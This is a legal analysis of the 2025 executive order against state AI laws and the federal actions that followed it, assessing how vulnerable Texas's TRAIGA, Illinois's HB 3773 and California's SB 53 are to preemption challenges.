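President Trump's order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), calls for a "minimally burdensome" national policy on AI. Until Congress adopts one, the order directs federal agencies to act against state laws that conflict with that policy. The table lists its main instructions.

| Instruction | Deadline | Result |
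|---|---|---|
| Justice Department: create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court | January 10, 2026 | Created by a memo of January 9 |
| Commerce Department: publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws | March 11 | Apparently never published |
| Commerce Department: deny some broadband money to states on the list | March 11 | Partial guidance on the money in September |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC): explain when consumer protection law overrides state laws that alter AI outputs | March 11 | Proposed on July 1, not final by late November |
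| Federal Communications Commission: consider a national disclosure standard for AI models | 90 days after the Commerce list | No deadline until the list appears |
| White House advisers: recommend a law to Congress | None | Framework released on March 20 |

State AI laws remain enforceable unless a court or Congress acts, as the law firm ZwillGen's *Trump Executive Order Targets State AI Laws* (2025) points out. An Illinois employer that ignored HB 3773 could not use Trump's executive order as a defense.

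ZwillGen also goes too far in describing child safety laws as carved out from the federal effort. The exception, in section 8(b), limits only what the president's advisers may recommend to Congress. It does not stop the Justice Department from suing over a law like New Hampshire's on chatbots and children. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations, but some states are forging ahead* (2026) reports that the White House has said it won't target state laws protecting children and consumers, but the order does not make that political promise binding.

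Section 8(b) also exempts state governments' purchase and use of AI. A federal law that followed the recommendation would therefore leave TRAIGA's ban on government social scoring in place.

### The missing list and the broadband money

The Commerce Department does not appear to have published its list, although some websites report that it did so on March 11. *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (Axios, 2026) found on April 24 that the department had not completed or publicly announced the list. *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026), which reviewed the year's main federal moves on November 29, does not mention one. So no state law has officially been labeled "onerous". The only law the order criticizes by name is Colorado's 2024 AI act, which the state has since replaced.

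The list matters mainly because the order would make states with onerous AI laws ineligible for "non-deployment" funds from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program, which Congress created in 2021 to pay for internet connections. These funds are the about $21 billion that states have left over after planning their networks.

The agency in charge, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, postponed its guidance on March 6 to review comments and meet state officials, according to Broadband Breakfast's *NTIA Needs More Time to Issue Guidance on Non-Deployment Funding, State AI Laws* (2026). In September it put some of the money into a new bidding round and promised to describe other uses later, according to Neenan's *Some Remaining BEAD Funds to be Used on New Bidding Round* (2026). States were still waiting at the end of that month, according to Keith's *Senators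 Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds* (2026). The delay affects every state, regardless of its AI laws.

A state that lost money over its AI law would have a good case. The Supreme Court requires Congress to state the conditions on a grant clearly, so that states know what they are accepting, and the 2021 act does not mention AI laws. House Energy and Commerce Democrats (2026) also argued in a March 10 letter that Congress had clearly identified the eligible uses of the money. The order partly allows for this problem by denying funds only "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law".

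Other federal grants could be a more practical way to pressure states. Agencies must consider whether to give discretionary grants only to states that have no conflicting AI law or that sign a binding agreement not to enforce one during the grant. Texas could honor such an agreement easily, because only its attorney general can sue under TRAIGA. Illinois could promise that its agencies would not pursue HB 3773 cases, but workers could still sue employers.

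### The cases against Colorado and Minnesota

xAI and the Justice Department both sued over Colorado's 2024 act, Broadband Breakfast reports. Colorado replaced the act before any court ruled, so the cases produced no precedent that other states must follow. They may still have added to the pressure on Colorado to weaken its law, though local businesses had been demanding changes since 2024.

ABC News reported on June 14 that the White House had given no sign that it would challenge a state AI law in court. That report is hard to reconcile with the Colorado case.

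The Justice Department has also filed in support of xAI against Minnesota. Minnesota is not one of the nine states whose AI laws took effect in January, so neither dispute directly tests TRAIGA or HB 3773.

Most states seem undeterred. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum said in the same Associated Press report that state lawmakers introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025, and that Republicans wrote some of them. Illinois passed a second AI law, on frontier models, that goes beyond SB 53 by requiring an independent auditor to check whether developers follow their own safety policies.

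### The FTC's proposal on altered outputs

On July 1, 2026, the FTC voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a policy statement about AI companies that secretly steer their systems' answers. Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. The FTC says that Colorado's AI act appears to coerce companies into altering outputs to serve the state's "ideological objectives", and that federal law implicitly preempts such an act where the two conflict.

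Colorado had already repealed the law at the center of the FTC's proposal, according to Sequeira's *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (2026), but the FTC also objects to the replacement. A passage reproduced in Compliance Alliance's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) refers to Colorado's "recently revised" act. The commission is concerned that an AI company could be liable when its customers use its product to discriminate, and might distort the product's answers to avoid liability, as Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Preemption of State AI Laws* (2026) explains.

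Under the proposal, mistakes caused by technical limits are not deceptive in themselves, although a company may not lie about how often they occur. The FTC also does not object when a company restricts answers to block illegal content or prevent cyberattacks, according to the law firm Spencer Fane.

A policy statement tells companies how an agency intends to enforce the law, but it does not have the force of a regulation. Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* stresses that this one does not itself preempt state law. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, told the FTC that the agency has no authority to preempt state law. That claim is too broad, since courts have long held that valid federal regulations can override state law. For the FTC to preempt a state law, however, that law would have to actually conflict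 with the FTC Act, and a court would have to agree that it does.

### Bills in Congress

Congress could override state AI laws, which the order cannot do. On June 4, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft that would have overridden state laws for three years. GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) describes the override as covering laws on AI development, which would have left more room for rules on how employers and others use AI. Critics attacked the draft from both sides. In Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), a safety group said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

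The same two representatives then sponsored a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). Section 9(b) would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting. States could keep generally applicable laws, rules for deployers and users, protections for minors, and rules on their own purchases.

SB 53 mostly covers transparency and incident reporting, so the bill targets laws like it. But SB 53 was already in force, so California could argue that its obligations are not "new". The audit requirement in Illinois's frontier law would face the same dispute. HB 3773 should survive because it regulates employers as users of AI. Most of TRAIGA should survive too, because its bans on harmful purposes fall outside the three areas.

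On November 19, Trahan published a summary of the bill that calls for "floor preemption", meaning federal law would set a minimum and states could keep stricter rules. A weaker Texas rule could not excuse a company from the federal duties, and California could keep any part of SB 53 that protects people better than the federal law does.

Deciding whether a federal or state law is stricter can be hard. Suppose a federal law required annual audits but gave developers 30 days to report a dangerous incident. SB 53 requires no audits but sets a 15-day deadline. A court that compared the laws as a whole might uphold only the federal one, while a court that compared them duty by duty would require developers to both do the audits and meet California's deadline. The second method better fits the purpose of a minimum standard, but Congress should specify it.

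Democrats take control of the House in January 2027, which makes a broad override less likely. They cannot easily enact a federal minimum standard on their own, because the president can veto it and overruling him takes two-thirds of each chamber. For now, companies must follow the state laws.

### The interstate commerce argument

The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate commerce between states. Courts infer from this that states may not unduly obstruct that commerce even when Congress has not acted, a rule called the dormant commerce clause. LawAI, a legal research group, expects the Justice Department's task force to rely on this rule.

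None of the three laws favors local companies over outsiders, which is one ground for challenging a state law. TRAIGA applies equally to a developer in Austin and one in Ohio, and most of the companies that SB 53 burdens most heavily are based in California.

A challenger can also argue that a state is regulating business in other states. The Supreme Court made this argument much weaker in 2023 with *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*. California had banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small spaces, although nearly all of its pork came from other states. The Court rejected the claim that a state law is almost automatically invalid if its practical effect is to control conduct outside the state.

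TRAIGA applies to developers whose systems are provided in Texas, and HB 3773 mainly concerns jobs in Illinois. SB 53 is more vulnerable to legal challenge because its definition of a frontier developer does not require any link to California. A French laboratory with no customers or staff in California would have a strong objection if the state penalized it. A court would probably limit the act to developers with a connection to California rather than strike it down.

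The last version of the argument relies on *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), under which a law that treats everyone equally is still invalid if its burden on interstate commerce is clearly excessive compared with its local benefits. The executive order similarly objects to 50 different sets of rules, which it says are particularly hard on start-ups.

SB 53's full duties apply only to large companies, many of which already published safety frameworks. Laws in New York and Illinois cover the same subjects, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), so a developer can probably reuse much of its work. TRAIGA and HB 3773 do apply to start-ups, but TRAIGA imposes few duties on a company with a lawful purpose. HB 3773 may require a national employer to use a different hiring tool in Illinois, which is inconvenient but normal in employment law. The complaint about 50 sets of rules is a reasonable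 argument for a federal statute, but it is unlikely to persuade a court to strike down any of these three laws.

### The argument from conflict with federal law

Congress can preempt state laws expressly or by regulating a subject so thoroughly that it leaves no room for them. The United States has no general AI statute, so neither form of preemption applies to these laws as a whole. The remaining ground is conflict with a federal law, which exists if a company cannot obey both laws or if the state law obstructs the federal law's purpose.

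The argument works only if a state law conflicts with a federal law, and the president's preference for light regulation is not a federal law. In *Kansas v. Garcia* (2020), the Supreme Court held that the Supremacy Clause gives priority to federal laws, not to the enforcement priorities or preferences of federal officers. A future disclosure standard from the Federal Communications Commission might qualify as federal law, but the commission would first have to show that its power over communications extends to AI models.

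TRAIGA has few conflicts with federal law. Its ban on discrimination relies on existing state and federal law to define unlawful discrimination. A chatbot company might invoke Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects online services from liability for content that others provide and overrides inconsistent state laws. Section 230 probably does not protect a company whose own model generates the messages.

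No federal law forbids the reports that California's SB 53 requires. SB 53 also lets developers follow a federal incident-reporting standard instead of the state's, if California has designated that standard as equivalent or stricter.

HB 3773 faces a more serious objection. Title VII preserves state employment laws unless they require or permit something Title VII prohibits, such as adjusting test scores by race. If HB 3773 has no business necessity defense, an employer with an accurate hiring tool could argue that adjusting scores is the only way to comply.

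Illinois could answer that the employer can use another tool or none. In *Mutual Pharmaceutical v. Bartlett* (2013), the Supreme Court rejected a similar argument, that a drug maker could avoid a conflict by no longer selling its drug. But the drug maker would have had to leave that market, while an Illinois employer can give up one tool and still hire people. The state would probably win, and it could remove most of the problem by recognizing a business necessity defense.

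### The argument about truthful outputs

The FTC's theory applies the conflict argument to what AI systems tell people. It has four premises:

1. Companies lead users to expect the most accurate answers their systems can reasonably give.
2. A state law makes a company change those answers for another purpose.
3. Users do not know about the change, so the company deceives them.
4. The FTC Act forbids the deception and therefore overrides the state law.

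Steptoe reports that the FTC cites an AI developer's finding that consumers accept AI outputs without further checking more than 90% of the time. This is good evidence that people trust AI systems, but weaker evidence that they expect them to put accuracy above everything else, since most users also know that chatbots refuse some requests.

The premise that state laws make AI models change truthful answers fails for SB 53, which requires developers to publish plans and reports but does not regulate what their models tell users. Federal officials are more likely to attack SB 53 as compelled speech, since the order directs the Commerce Department to look for disclosure laws that compel speech. The premise also mostly fails for TRAIGA. That law bars companies from designing chatbots to encourage suicide, but complying does not require changing truthful answers. It also does not treat disparate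 impact alone as proof of discrimination, so developers do not need to adjust accurate results to avoid liability.

HB 3773 does give employers a reason to change outputs. If a résumé tool ranks one racial group lower, the employer may have to alter the rankings or stop using them. But the original rankings are not necessarily truthful, because a tool trained on a biased manager's judgments can be wrong about who will do a job well.

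Illinois doesn't require anyone to hide that an AI tool has been adjusted to avoid discrimination, so complying with its law need not involve deception. An employer that asks its vendor for a tool that doesn't use zip codes knows what it is getting. The FTC's theory of deception can also cover the expectations of people the tool is used on, such as job applicants, but the employer can tell them about the adjustment too. HB 3773 already requires employers to give notice that they use AI, and that notice could include the explanation.

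The FTC accepts that clear disclosure can prevent deception, but says a line buried in the terms of service may not be enough. Complying with both laws is not impossible if a company can do so by being honest.

To override HB 3773, the FTC would then have to argue that the law is an obstacle to the purpose of the FTC Act. Arnold & Porter suggests the agency could argue that state laws make hidden distortion more likely by pressuring companies to alter outputs in ways that are hard to explain. But a court that accepted this argument would be striking down a civil rights law because some companies might respond to it dishonestly. The more natural remedy is for the FTC to sue those companies.

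### Which law is most exposed

| | Interstate commerce | Conflict with existing federal law | Truthful outputs | H.R. 9925 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRAIGA | Weak argument | Weak argument | Very weak argument | Mostly outside the override |
| HB 3773 | Very weak argument | Plausible, but probably fails | Plausible, but probably fails | Protected as a rule for users of AI |
| SB 53 | Weak argument, except over developers with no link to California | Weak argument | Does not apply | Main target, unless Congress adopts a floor |

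HB 3773 is the most vulnerable of the three laws to a court challenge, because it is the only one that can make a company liable for an AI system's unintended results. Uncertainty about its business necessity defense adds to that risk. Preemption by Congress is probably a larger threat, and SB 53 is the most exposed to it, since a federal statute could displace that law even if every current legal argument against it failed.

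TRAIGA is the safest from federal challenge because its reliance on intent and its light duties match the administration's preferences. A task force looking for onerous laws would be unlikely to target it first.

### Governor Abbott's signing statement

Texas officials were already worried about losing federal money when they adopted TRAIGA. In his June 2025 signing statement, Governor Greg Abbott told state agencies to protect federal funding if federal law barred the state from enforcing the act. The US Senate was then considering a proposal to tie broadband money to a pause on state AI laws. Nine days after Abbott signed the act, senators voted 99 to 1 to remove the proposal.

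The December 2025 executive order probably doesn't trigger Abbott's instruction, because it does not bar Texas from enforcing anything. Abbott's statement also has limited force because it is not part of the act, and the attorney general, who enforces TRAIGA, is elected separately and does not answer to the governor. The statement could matter more to the Department of Information Resources, which runs the sandbox.

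### State laws that override local ones

Texas and California also prevent their own cities and counties from making certain AI rules. Section 552.003 of TRAIGA overrides any local ordinance, resolution, rule or other regulation "regarding the use of artificial intelligence systems". That wording covers far more than the conduct TRAIGA regulates. For example, Houston could not require private employers to test hiring software for bias, even though the state has no such requirement.

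The section may even stop a city from limiting its own use of AI. If Austin's council passed an ordinance banning police from using face recognition, someone could argue that it is a local regulation on the use of AI. The city could reply that the legislature meant to stop cities from regulating others, not from managing their own departments. That reading seems more sensible, but nothing in the section expressly supports it.

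SB 53 overrides only local rules adopted since the start of 2025 on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. San Francisco therefore cannot require its own safety reports from AI laboratories, but SB 53 does not stop it from regulating landlords' software or its own police.
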